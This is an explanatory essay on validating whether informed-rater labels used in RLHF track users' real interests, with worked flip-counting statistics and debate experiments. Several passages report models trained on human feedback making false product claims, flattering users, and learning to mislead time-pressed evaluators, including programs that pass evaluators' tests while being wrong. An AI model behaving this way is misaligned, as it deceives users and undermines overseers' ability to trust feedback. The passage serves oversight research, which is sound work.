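# Validating whether informed-rater labels track users' real interests

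## What informed-rater labels are and what they claim

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's judgements of the assistants' answers. A judge who lacks an important fact can judge wrongly, and training then passes the error on to the assistant. One proposed remedy is to give judges the missing information, collect their judgements again, and treat the new ones as corrected for bias. Testing that claim requires a measure other than the judgements themselves.

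Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a store's chatbot which of three models has it. The chatbot names two. The shopper buys one, rates the conversation five stars out of five, and discovers after delivery that the set lacks 8K resolution. The other model lacks it too. The purchase and rating are hypothetical, but the false answer is a real one reported in *RLHS* (2025), from a language model that Liang, Hu and colleagues had trained on ratings given at the end of each chat.

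The shopper's five stars are a label, which is a recorded human judgement of an AI output, usually a rating or a choice between two answers. Developers use labels to train or evaluate a model. This label is naive because the shopper knew only what the chat had supplied. If the shopper rates the same chat again once the television is on the wall, the new rating is an informed label, meaning a label the rater gives the same output after receiving evidence, expertise or more time, or after seeing the consequences. A flip is a case in which the informed label differs from the naive one, as it would if the shopper now gave the chat one star.

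Labels shape assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on human labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers for the model to imitate, then rank the model's own answers to thousands of prompts. Because people can't rank every answer a model might give, OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would score new answers. It then trained the assistant to give answers with high predicted scores.

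A standard reward model gives each answer a score r. Its designers fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the odds are even. If A scores two points higher, raters should choose it about 88% of the time. The formula includes nothing about the television itself, so if raters prefer the chat that promised 8K, the fit assigns a higher r to promises of 8K, whether or not they are true.

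Raters prefer the false promise because an on-the-spot rating contains a prediction. The quality of shopping advice depends mostly on what happens after the chat, so the shopper has to forecast how the purchase will turn out, and that forecast rests on what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues write the shopper's perceived value as an average over the shopper's beliefs, E[U(s)] with s drawn from b, where s is the true state of the world, U(s) is what the shopper gets out of it, and b is what the shopper believes about s after the chat. The assistant can change b without changing s. Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper and one without it is worth −1. If the shopper thinks the two are equally likely, the expected value is 0. An assurance that raises the shopper's estimate of the chance of 8K to 95% raises the expected value to 0.9, and presumably raises the rating too, though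 the television is the same. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism, can earn good labels in a similar way.

### Ways of informing a rater

The standard advice is to give raters more information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, lists fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval grounding (tying answers to documents) as remedies for cases where raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. These remedies affect different rater beliefs, and each leaves many others unchanged.

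Source documents are the simplest way to inform a rater. The shopper can check the 8K claim in seconds against the manufacturer's specification sheet. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that human judges may search for a cited source on the web or preview it in the rating interface. It proposes similar access for AI judges, whose preferences can depend on surface features such as the length of a response. A document corrects beliefs only about the claims it covers, so it doesn't help the rater judge what it omits, such as whether a cheaper set would have been good enough. It also doesn't change the rater's fondness for a friendly tone.

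More time can help a rater catch a misread sentence or a hasty click, but it adds no facts unless the rater looks something up. The shopper who thinks about the chat for another hour still believes the 8K claim.

Expert knowledge changes what raters notice in a text. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had a GPT-5.6 model answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, in its default manner, as a friend and as a therapist. They then looked for endorsement, meaning agreement with the poster's own account of what caused the trouble or who was in the wrong. Lay raters, by majority vote, caught only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had marked. They also found all three roles about equally helpful, although the friend endorsed more than the default and the therapist less. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated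 Abuse* (2026) similarly reports that participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had judged perfect and imperfect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants rated how confident they were in following the advice and how difficult it was, and people can feel confident about following bad advice.

Economists make a related assumption when they treat expert consumers' purchases as a guide to what everyone would buy with full information. However, expertise is general knowledge, so a clinician who reads a post about a cruel boss knows more than a lay reader about the effects endorsement can have, but doesn't know any more about the boss.

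Opposing arguments supply objections that the rater would not have thought of. Two advisers, often AI systems, argue for opposite answers, and the rater judges between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that results may differ across studies because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. The rater still has to tell a true argument from one that is only persuasive, and debate does not teach that skill.

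Showing raters the consequences of a decision addresses the shopper's problem most directly, because it replaces a forecast with a result. A hindsight rating is one made after the rater learns how the user's decision turned out. Real consequences are slow to arrive, and letting people act on bad advice to collect data is hard to defend, so Liang and colleagues had a model generate the consequences and showed those to the raters, a procedure known as simulated hindsight. They argue that the simulating model may well be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user. Even if this argument about incentives holds, inaccurate consequences can still produce inaccurate labels. Real outcomes are also an imperfect guide, because the shopper learns nothing about the two sets they didn't buy, and good advice sometimes ends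 badly through bad luck.

### The claim in two strengths

A bias-corrected label is an informed label that someone claims shows what serves the user, without the naive label's errors. People can mean two different things by that claim.

The weak claim is that informed labels match the user's interests more closely than naive labels do. When raters choose between two answers, this means that informed raters pick the better one for the user more often than naive raters do. The strong claim is that informed labels have no systematic error. Informed raters may still make mistakes, but their mistakes are not biased towards any particular kind of answer.

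A label can be written as u + b + e, where u is the answer's real value to the user, b is an error that depends on the kind of answer (confident, long, flattering), and e is random error that averages zero. The weak claim requires only that the informed label be closer to u on average. The strong claim requires b = 0 for every kind of answer the assistant might produce. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of e but not b. Training makes b matter more because it selects for high-scoring answers, and some of those score high only because of b. So the weak claim may be enough for comparing two finished assistants, but training hard against the labels requires something much closer to the strong claim.

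A failure that Liang and colleagues report shows how labels could satisfy the weak claim and still fail the strong one. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A model trained on partial hindsight, in which the evaluator sees only some of the consequences, recommended A as the only machine that met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The racks do adjust, so a rater who learns the outcome of that purchase has no reason to mark the chat down. The outcome would expose a false claim about A's racks, but it doesn't reveal that the customer could have paid $180 less.

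### Why a flip supports neither claim

Even if raters change their labels in a third of cases after seeing the evidence, the new labels may not be more accurate than the old ones.

The added information may have corrupted the rater's judgment instead of improving it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 as true or false before and after AI advice, and scored their judgments against expert-verified answers. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for the right answer only half the time. In others, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In both set-ups, the models had reference sources to cite as evidence.

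Among judges whose prior beliefs matched the scientific consensus, the single adviser changed 38.3% of answers, and accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate changed 24.1% of answers, and accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1%. The two kinds of advice corrected wrong answers at nearly the same rate, but the single adviser turned far more right answers wrong. With the single adviser, 22.9% of sessions went from right to wrong, which leaves about 15.4% that went from wrong to right. With debate, the figures were 8.6% and about 15.5%.

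The single adviser changed 34.8% of answers among judges sceptical of the consensus, close to the rate for the other group. The sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%, while the other group's fell, so the share of answers changed does not by itself show which group improved.

Information that comes from a model may also anchor raters to the model's judgment. In a 2024 study, expert annotators who sorted transcripts by topic agreed with a language model's output 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions first. *The LLM Effect* concludes that the suggestions anchored the experts. Good suggestions would also raise agreement, and a developer who saw only the changed labels could not tell the two explanations apart.

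Some flips would happen even without new information. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences. A rater who holds a judgement that loosely may well give a different one a week later, regardless of any documents they read in between.

### Whose interests, and how well a label measures them

A rater can be well informed and careful but still judge a response by something other than the user's interests. Suppose a shopper who does not care about contrast asks an assistant for the cheapest 8K television, and the assistant correctly finds it. A professional television reviewer then rates the chat and marks the advice down because the set has poor contrast. The reviewer's expertise makes the label a worse measure of the shopper's interests, and knowing more about televisions would not correct this.

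Paid raters have aims that come with the job. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers' preferences reflected the instructions, the people who gave them and the setting of paid work, and that labelers could not see the context in which an answer would be used. They add that a business customer may want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles raters might have: extending the designers' own judgements to new cases, giving evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Talk of bias correction fits the evidence role, with the user's interests as the fact in question. If raters are instead hired to extend company policy, giving them more information makes their labels a better guide to that policy.

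When the user is the rater, the two no longer have different aims, but the user's report may still be inaccurate. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares outsiders' labels of writers' emotions with the writers' own, and acknowledges that nobody can verify from outside whether the writers' labels matched what they felt.

A label's reliability is how far repeated or parallel judgements agree, and its validity is how far it measures what it is meant to measure, here the user's interests. If twenty shoppers hear the same false assurance about 8K and all give five stars, their labels are perfectly reliable, but a developer can't use them to judge whether the advice was good.

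Low reliability limits how valid labels can be, even when the raters are informed. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Experts can agree much less: *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 among mental health experts rating how responses handled boundaries. This statistic is near 0 when ratings depend on the rater and near 1 when they depend on the response. Averaging over raters helps with some qualities more than others. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found moderate reliability for usefulness and satisfaction after pooling outsiders' ratings of transcripts, but much less for rapport. Many ratings meant to measure separate qualities also reflected one general impression, so the raters may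 have agreed partly on whether they liked the chat.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that before asking how to combine labels, developers should ask whether the labels express preferences at all. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the choice of raters matters, but not which verdict was right.

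To check whether a label is valid, researchers compare it with a criterion, a measure they obtain independently of the label. The criterion must be independent because if researchers check the label against the same specification sheet that informed the rater, a match shows only that the rater read the sheet. Researchers could use five kinds of criterion, but each tests something narrower than whether a label is bias-corrected.

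| Criterion | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Verifiable answers | On questions with a known answer, do informed labels favour the correct one more often than naive labels do? |
| Assigned goals | When an experimenter gives users a goal, do informed labels favour the advice that achieves it? |
| What happened to users | Do people who receive the answers that informed labels favour end up better off? |
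| What users say later | Do users still approve of the advice, or regret following it, once they have lived with the result? |
| Agreement among independent experts | Do experts who judge the same output separately reach the same verdict? |

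## Setting up a fair comparison with the uninformed label

For all five criteria, a developer collects naive and informed labels on the same outputs and scores both against the criterion. Choosing the criterion before seeing the labels matters, because someone who has already seen them can usually find a criterion that makes those labels look good.

### What to settle before collecting labels

The developer starts by writing down the claim, the users it concerns and the criterion. For the television chats, the claim might be that raters who have read the manufacturers' specification sheets pick the better of two answers more often than raters who haven't. "Better" needs a definition a stranger could apply, such as leading the shopper to a television that meets every requirement they stated. The users are the people who ask this store's chatbot for advice, and the criterion could be a technician's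 inspection of the televisions.

Suppose the developer instead tries five criteria afterwards and publishes whichever one shows a significant gain. If the informed labels are no better, and each criterion has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a gain, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Writing predictions down beforehand also makes it harder to forget predictions that fail. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) preregistered a prediction that annotators would work faster with a language model's suggestions on screen, then reported that they didn't.

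The outputs should come from the model that the developer intends to train. Raters' errors depend on the kind of answer they are rating, so a gain measured on an older, clumsier chatbot may not hold for one whose false promises are more convincing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) drew its 1,918 test sentences from a realistic range of responses that Google's Gemini models had given to users.

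A random sample may contain few of the rare cases that matter most. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend sampling such cases at a higher rate. Their example is mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. The analyst then has to weight these cases by their real share of use. If information raises accuracy by 12 points in ordinary chats and lowers it by 10 points in crises, the gain across real use is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 10 = 10.9 points. Without the weights, a sample in which half the conversations are crises would give a gain of 1 point.

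### Who gets the information, and who must not see the labels

The simplest way to get both labels on the same output is to ask the same rater twice. The rater has to give the naive label before seeing the information, since nobody can reliably reconstruct what they would have thought without it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a multilingual annotation project that follows this order, showing annotators a model's outputs only after they have made their own judgements.

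Asking twice also gives the rater a second look, which may improve the label by itself. To separate this effect from the effect of the specification sheet, the developer can have everyone give a naive label, then give the sheet to a random half and ask the other half to look again without it. If accuracy rises by 12 points in the informed half and by 3 in the other, the sheet accounts for 9 of the 12 points. The assignment has to be random because raters who volunteer to read a sheet are probably more careful to begin with.

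The two groups also have to work at the same time. Jain and colleagues asked online workers whether sentences were factually accurate, gave some of them help from an AI fact-checker, and scored everyone against labels from high-quality raters. Workers without help were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave of the study and 82.7% in the last, when the pool had more practice. If the researchers had compared naive labels from the first wave with informed labels from the last, they would have attributed to the AI's help a 7.6-point gain that workers made without it.

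For their main comparison, Jain and colleagues split the pool into groups with no raters in common. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw its search results and quoted evidence. Using separate groups avoids the second-look problem, but some labels flip between groups only because different people rated the sentence. Those flips cancel out on average but make the estimate noisier.

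The same experiment shows why the developer should specify what "information" includes. When the fact-checker's verdict was correct, seeing its evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Evidence alone made no significant difference when the verdict was wrong, but raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on those sentences than raters with no help. A developer who shows raters a verdict along with the documents is therefore testing a different claim, that raters should trust the verdict. By the last wave, even the evidence no longer helped significantly, so a measured gain holds only for raters of roughly the same skill.

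The criterion judge, here the technician, should see neither label. A technician who knows that the informed rater preferred answer B may look harder for B's merits. Dubois and colleagues similarly advise that human raters checking an automated grader should ideally know neither the grader's output nor the result the researcher expects, and should see the cases in random order. If the technician receives only flips, they can infer that the raters disagreed on every case. Mixing in some unflipped cases prevents this, and the developer will need those cases anyway to estimate how many errors remain.

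### Counting the flips

When a label is a choice between two answers and the criterion favours one of them, every flip either repairs an error or creates one. A right flip replaces a wrong label with a right one, and a wrong flip does the reverse. Where the naive and informed labels agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases add equally to both accuracy scores and drop out of the difference:

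gain in accuracy = (right flips − wrong flips) / all cases

Suppose the naive labels are right on 620 of 1,000 chats. The information flips 200 labels, 160 correctly and 40 incorrectly. The informed labels are therefore right on 620 + 160 − 40 = 740 chats, a gain of 120/1,000, or 12 percentage points. In a study with a second-look group, the developer calculates each group's gain this way and subtracts the second-look group's gain from the informed group's.

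If a fraction f of all labels flips and a share p of those flips is right, accuracy rises by f(2p − 1), which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. When p is one half, accuracy stays the same however many labels flip. When Rahman and colleagues' single adviser made judges less accurate, only about 40% of the flips were right.

If the information made the labels neither better nor worse on balance, right and wrong flips would be equally likely. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from an even split. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which here gives (160 − 40)²/200 = 72. By chance alone, the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends this test over the usual one for a difference between two proportions when two classifiers judge the same cases.

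The test ignores cases without a flip, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out. When there are few flips, an exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution directly. Eight right flips out of ten is the same 80% share as in the example, but a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided about 11% of the time. The example's 200 flips give a much more precise estimate, with a 95% interval for the gain of roughly 9.3 to 14.7 points.

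Checking only the flips can avoid most of the checking. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, compared two versions of a neural network that screens heart recordings for an irregular rhythm. The versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts checked only those. But to estimate the new version's accuracy, the team had to assume how common the condition was and how accurate the old version was. Based on an earlier study, they assumed the old version cleared 72.7% of recordings without the condition. In a second set of patients, where experts checked every recording, it cleared 81.4%. A developer who relies on an old estimate of naive accuracy could be wrong by as much.

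In the television example, checking only the flips would show that informed accuracy is somewhere between 16% and 96%, depending on how many of the 800 unflipped labels are right. In fact 220 of those are wrong, so the informed labels contain 260 errors, and checking the flips would find only 40 of them. To support the weak claim, that informed labels are closer to the user's interests, the developer needs to know only the gain. The strong claim, that informed labels have no systematic error, depends on all 260 errors, so the developer would also have to check a random sample of the unflipped cases.

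The shortcut also fails for some other scores, including F1, which developers often use to grade yes-or-no classifiers. F1 combines the share of a classifier's "yes" verdicts that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two classifiers disagree on three of ten items. Even with the true answers to those three items fixed, the first classifier can score 0.20 against the second's 0, or 0.80 against 0.86, depending on the true answers to the other seven. A developer who plans to report F1 therefore can't assume that checking the flips will show which label is better.

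### When the criterion is wrong

Real criteria are sometimes wrong, and the damage depends on whether their errors coincide with the raters'. Suppose the technician gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of cases. On average, 16 of the 160 right flips will then count as wrong, and 4 of the 40 wrong flips will count as right. Suppose instead that the technician is wrong only on 20 of the 40 wrong flips, making the same mistake as the informed rater.

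| Criterion | Flips counted as right | Flips counted as wrong | Measured gain | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 160 | 40 | 12 points | 72 |
| Random errors on 10% of cases | 148 | 52 | 9.6 points | 46 |
| Shares half of the informed rater's wrong flips | 180 | 20 | 16 points | 128 |

A random error rate e multiplies the gain by (1 − 2e). The 2 appears because a mistaken verdict moves a flip from one count to the other. If e is 10%, the factor is 0.8, which turns a gain of 12 points into 9.6. Random errors shrink the gain but can't change its sign unless the criterion is wrong more than half the time. A developer who knows e can divide by the factor to recover the 12 points. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods for a related problem in medicine, estimating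 a new test's accuracy against a reference with known error rates.

Shared error is worse than random error because it makes the informed labels look better than they are. In the table, the criterion that shares the rater's mistakes is wrong on only 20 cases, against about 100 for the random one, yet it distorts the gain more and nearly doubles the McNemar statistic. Collecting more labels only narrows the estimate around 16 points. Shared error can even produce a measured gain when the true gain is zero. With 100 right flips and 100 wrong ones, a criterion that shares half of the wrong ones gives a measured gain of 10 points.

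The usual cause is a shared source. Say a manufacturer's specification sheet wrongly lists a TV as 8K. The informed rater reads the sheet and gives a low rating to a chat that correctly warned the shopper against the TV. The technician, short of time, checks the same sheet instead of the screen and agrees with the rater. The same thing would happen if they used two websites that had both copied the sheet, although the sources would look independent. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that errors often can't be assumed to be independent when a classifier and its reference are based on the same process.

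AI help can lead many raters to make the same errors. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 410 annotators assigned themes to quotes from community conversations, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 suggestions against both sets of labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen the suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed them. Annotators with suggestions failed comprehension checks no more often than the others, so a developer couldn't have caught the problem by screening out inattentive people.

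A second model may not be an independent criterion either. Meta's Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of the unassisted annotators. The task has no answer key, so the two models may have agreed more because both were right where the annotators were wrong, or because they shared the same misreadings.

Research on medical tests shows how large the distortion can get. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test truly detects 80% of infections and the reference detects only half. If the two tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the test appears to detect 96%, because the patients whom both miss never count as infected. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015), an imperfect reference usually had little effect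 on the estimated difference between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors closely tracked the reference's and the other's did not. Comparisons of informed and naive labels can easily fit that pattern, because the informed rater may have read the same document the criterion is based on, while the naive rater read nothing.

If the criterion shares the naive rater's mistakes instead, the gain looks smaller than it is. This could happen if the developer used other shoppers' opinions as the criterion, since many shoppers would believe the same false promise. In either case, the developer should trace the criterion's facts to their source. A technician who switches the television on, for example, has a source that neither rater used.

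### Faults that remain with a perfect criterion

Raters who receive a document that contradicts the chatbot may guess that the researcher wants a lower mark and give one. This is a demand effect, and it inflates the gain when the documents point to the right answer, as a developer's test documents usually will. The extra accuracy in those cases is real, but it comes from following a hint, and raters who follow hints will also follow a document that is wrong or irrelevant.

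*Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes two kinds of control group that economists use to study how information changes behaviour. A passive control group receives no information, and an active control group receives different information. For the television chats, an active control group could receive an equally long sheet about the set's speakers. Both groups would then have the same reason to suspect that someone wants to change their minds, and the difference between them would come mostly from the information about 8K.

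Flips may also cluster in one topic. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 chats concern screen resolution and contain 125 right flips and 5 wrong ones, while the other 750 contain 35 right and 35 wrong. The overall gain is still 12 points, but it is 48 points for resolution and zero for everything else. If only 5% of real chats concern resolution, the gain in use will be 2.4 points. If resolution is more common in real use than in the sample, the 12 points will be too low. The McNemar statistic also overstates the certainty, because 125 flips that all depend on one specification sheet are closer to one piece of evidence than to 125. The developer can correct for this by estimating the uncertainty with each sheet, instead of each chat, as the unit.

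The average can also under-represent the people with the most at stake. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) argues that people whose decisions depend heavily on a fact tend to look it up before the experiment begins. Their beliefs then change little when a researcher informs them, so standard estimates give them too little weight and understate how much beliefs affect decisions. If shoppers rate their own chats, those who most need 8K may already have read the sheet, and most of the flips would then come from shoppers who hardly care.

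An average gain can hide a loss for some users. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 chats come from shoppers on tight budgets, and the added information is a set of professional reviews that lead raters to favour more expensive televisions. These 100 chats have 5 right flips and 25 wrong ones, so accuracy falls by 20 points. The other 900 have 155 right flips and 15 wrong ones, so accuracy rises by nearly 16 points. The total is again 160 right flips against 40 wrong ones. The developer should name such groups before collecting labels and sample enough of each to detect a loss, because searching dozens of groups afterwards will turn up some apparent losses by chance.

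Counting flips within each group shows who gains and who loses, but not which labels serve the worst-off group better. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that this comparison needs each group's absolute error, including on cases where the two sets of labels agree. If naive labels are right for 90% of the budget shoppers, informed labels are still right for 70%. Naive labels are then right for only 59% of the other shoppers, so the worst-off group does better under informed labels. If naive labels are right for only 50% of the budget shoppers, informed labels are right for 30%, and the worst-off group does better under naive labels. The flips are identical in both cases, so the developer has to check some of the budget shoppers' unflipped chats to learn which case applies.

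## Checking labels on questions with verifiable answers

An answer key is the simplest criterion to apply. The developer collects questions with known answers, has the assistant answer them, and then collects naive and informed labels from raters who don't see the key.

Whoever chooses the raters' documents should not know the correct answers either. Otherwise, a rater who believes every document will look accurate. Experiments with AI advisers usually avoid this problem by making the advisers argue for the wrong answer as often as the right one.

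Overall accuracy can hide the mistakes that matter most. If an assistant answers 80% of questions correctly, a rater who approves every answer is right 80% of the time but catches no errors. The developer should therefore report false approvals (the share of wrong answers that raters accept) separately from false rejections (the share of right answers that they reject). Information that only makes raters more suspicious will reduce false approvals but increase false rejections.

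### Raters working against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of check on language models before and after RLHF, using two tasks. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right. In the second, from the APPS dataset, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Ten students who knew Python then had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

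The team sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Evaluators never saw the same question twice, did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct judgements. For the reading task, the team trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from general preferences between chatbot answers.

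| Task and training reward | False approvals, before → after | All errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Evaluators also approved 6 to 14 points more answers overall, although the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, evaluators' accuracy after training was below chance, even though they had the story in front of them.

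The programming task suggests how this happened. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote. The programs had also become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the result may come from major bugs in the training. On the reading task, the code cut each story so short that the model usually couldn't see the part containing the answer. The reward models didn't see the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. When the critics repeated the general-reward experiment with the full story, a newer model and step-by-step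 reasoning, the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. They didn't repeat the other two experiments or use human evaluators. The original team replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check long documents.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and the 24-point rise is a poor estimate of what a well-run training process would do. The critique has less bearing on the human judgements, because evaluators still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers on the reading task, whatever produced them. The same raters can therefore become much less accurate on the same questions when the assistant's answers change.

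The experiment had no informed raters, so it measured how often hurried labels are wrong but did not test a remedy. A developer could add a second group who read the story with no time limit. However, three to five people who read that way decided QuALITY's answer key, so if the new group matched it, the developer would learn only that careful readers agree with each other. The programming key is more independent because a computer produces it by running the code.

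### Informing the judge through debate and consultation

Experiments on debate compare judges with and without help. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges questions from QuALITY without the stories they were about. Before reading arguments, the judges nearly always gave each answer close to a 50% chance. They then read arguments from people who had the story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Some sessions were debates. In the others, called consultancies, a single expert defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the experts and tested both people and models as judges.

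*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* removed the hidden story. Its 507 human judges assessed claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, and the researchers recruited them so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no source text or verified quotations.

| Experiment | Naive accuracy | After consultancy | After debate | With the source text |
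|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 89% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, consultancy group | 51.3% | 48.8% | | |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, debate group | 41.3% | | 57.6% | |

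Neither QuALITY experiment gave its own human judges the full story. The 89% comes from the dataset's creators, who measured it on the set of harder questions that both teams drew from. Khan and colleagues expect the figure to be higher for the questions they selected, because they kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Their human judges may therefore have been more than one point below expert accuracy.

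The last row shows the difference between the weak and strong claims. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, a statistically significant gain, so the informed labels were better than the naive ones, but they were still wrong 42% of the time. When groups voted after a debate, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Keeping only the most confident judgements also raised accuracy, to 75% at the strictest cut-off the researchers report, but only 28% of the judgements remained.

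Much of the benefit in the QuALITY experiments seems to come from the judge not being able to read the story. Even a consultant who is wrong half the time can help, because the judge sees real quotations from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It clearly beat answering without help only when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, and even then it did worse than giving the judge the article. When debaters and judge had the same information, as in the mathematics and logic tasks, debate helped little or not at all. A developer who has a readable document should therefore start by showing it to raters.

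The results may also depend on whether advisers choose which answer to defend. In the experiments in the table, researchers assigned the answer, but a real assistant argues for the one it chooses. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose, judges found it just as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Judges who watched a debate were less likely to follow a wrong choice. Labels from raters who consult a single AI system may therefore repeat that system's mistakes, and those mistakes may be harder to catch as the system becomes more persuasive. Using models as judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy, while more persuasive debaters raised it.

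The errors in Michael and colleagues' human experiments suggest why. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled expert could presumably do that better. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would be less likely to do. A third of the mistaken debates went wrong at least partly because the judge stopped too early.

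Judges who already have an AI system's answer are harder to help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two attempts. In one, judges had to consider a system's arguments for both possible answers. In the other, everyone could research GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. The paper concludes that it is difficult to usefully help people who know that a system is usually, but not always, right. Most people who rate a modern assistant are in this position.

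Choosing between two answers, one of them correct, is also easier than much real rating work, where both answers may be wrong or the rater may see only one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a format closer to training: a judge sees a problem, one proposed answer and a critic's argument, then decides the answer's reward. A developer should check labels in the format that training will use, since a rater who can pick the better of two answers may still approve a bad one shown alone.

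If the raters are models, the developer needs to test each one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### An assistant that is always wrong

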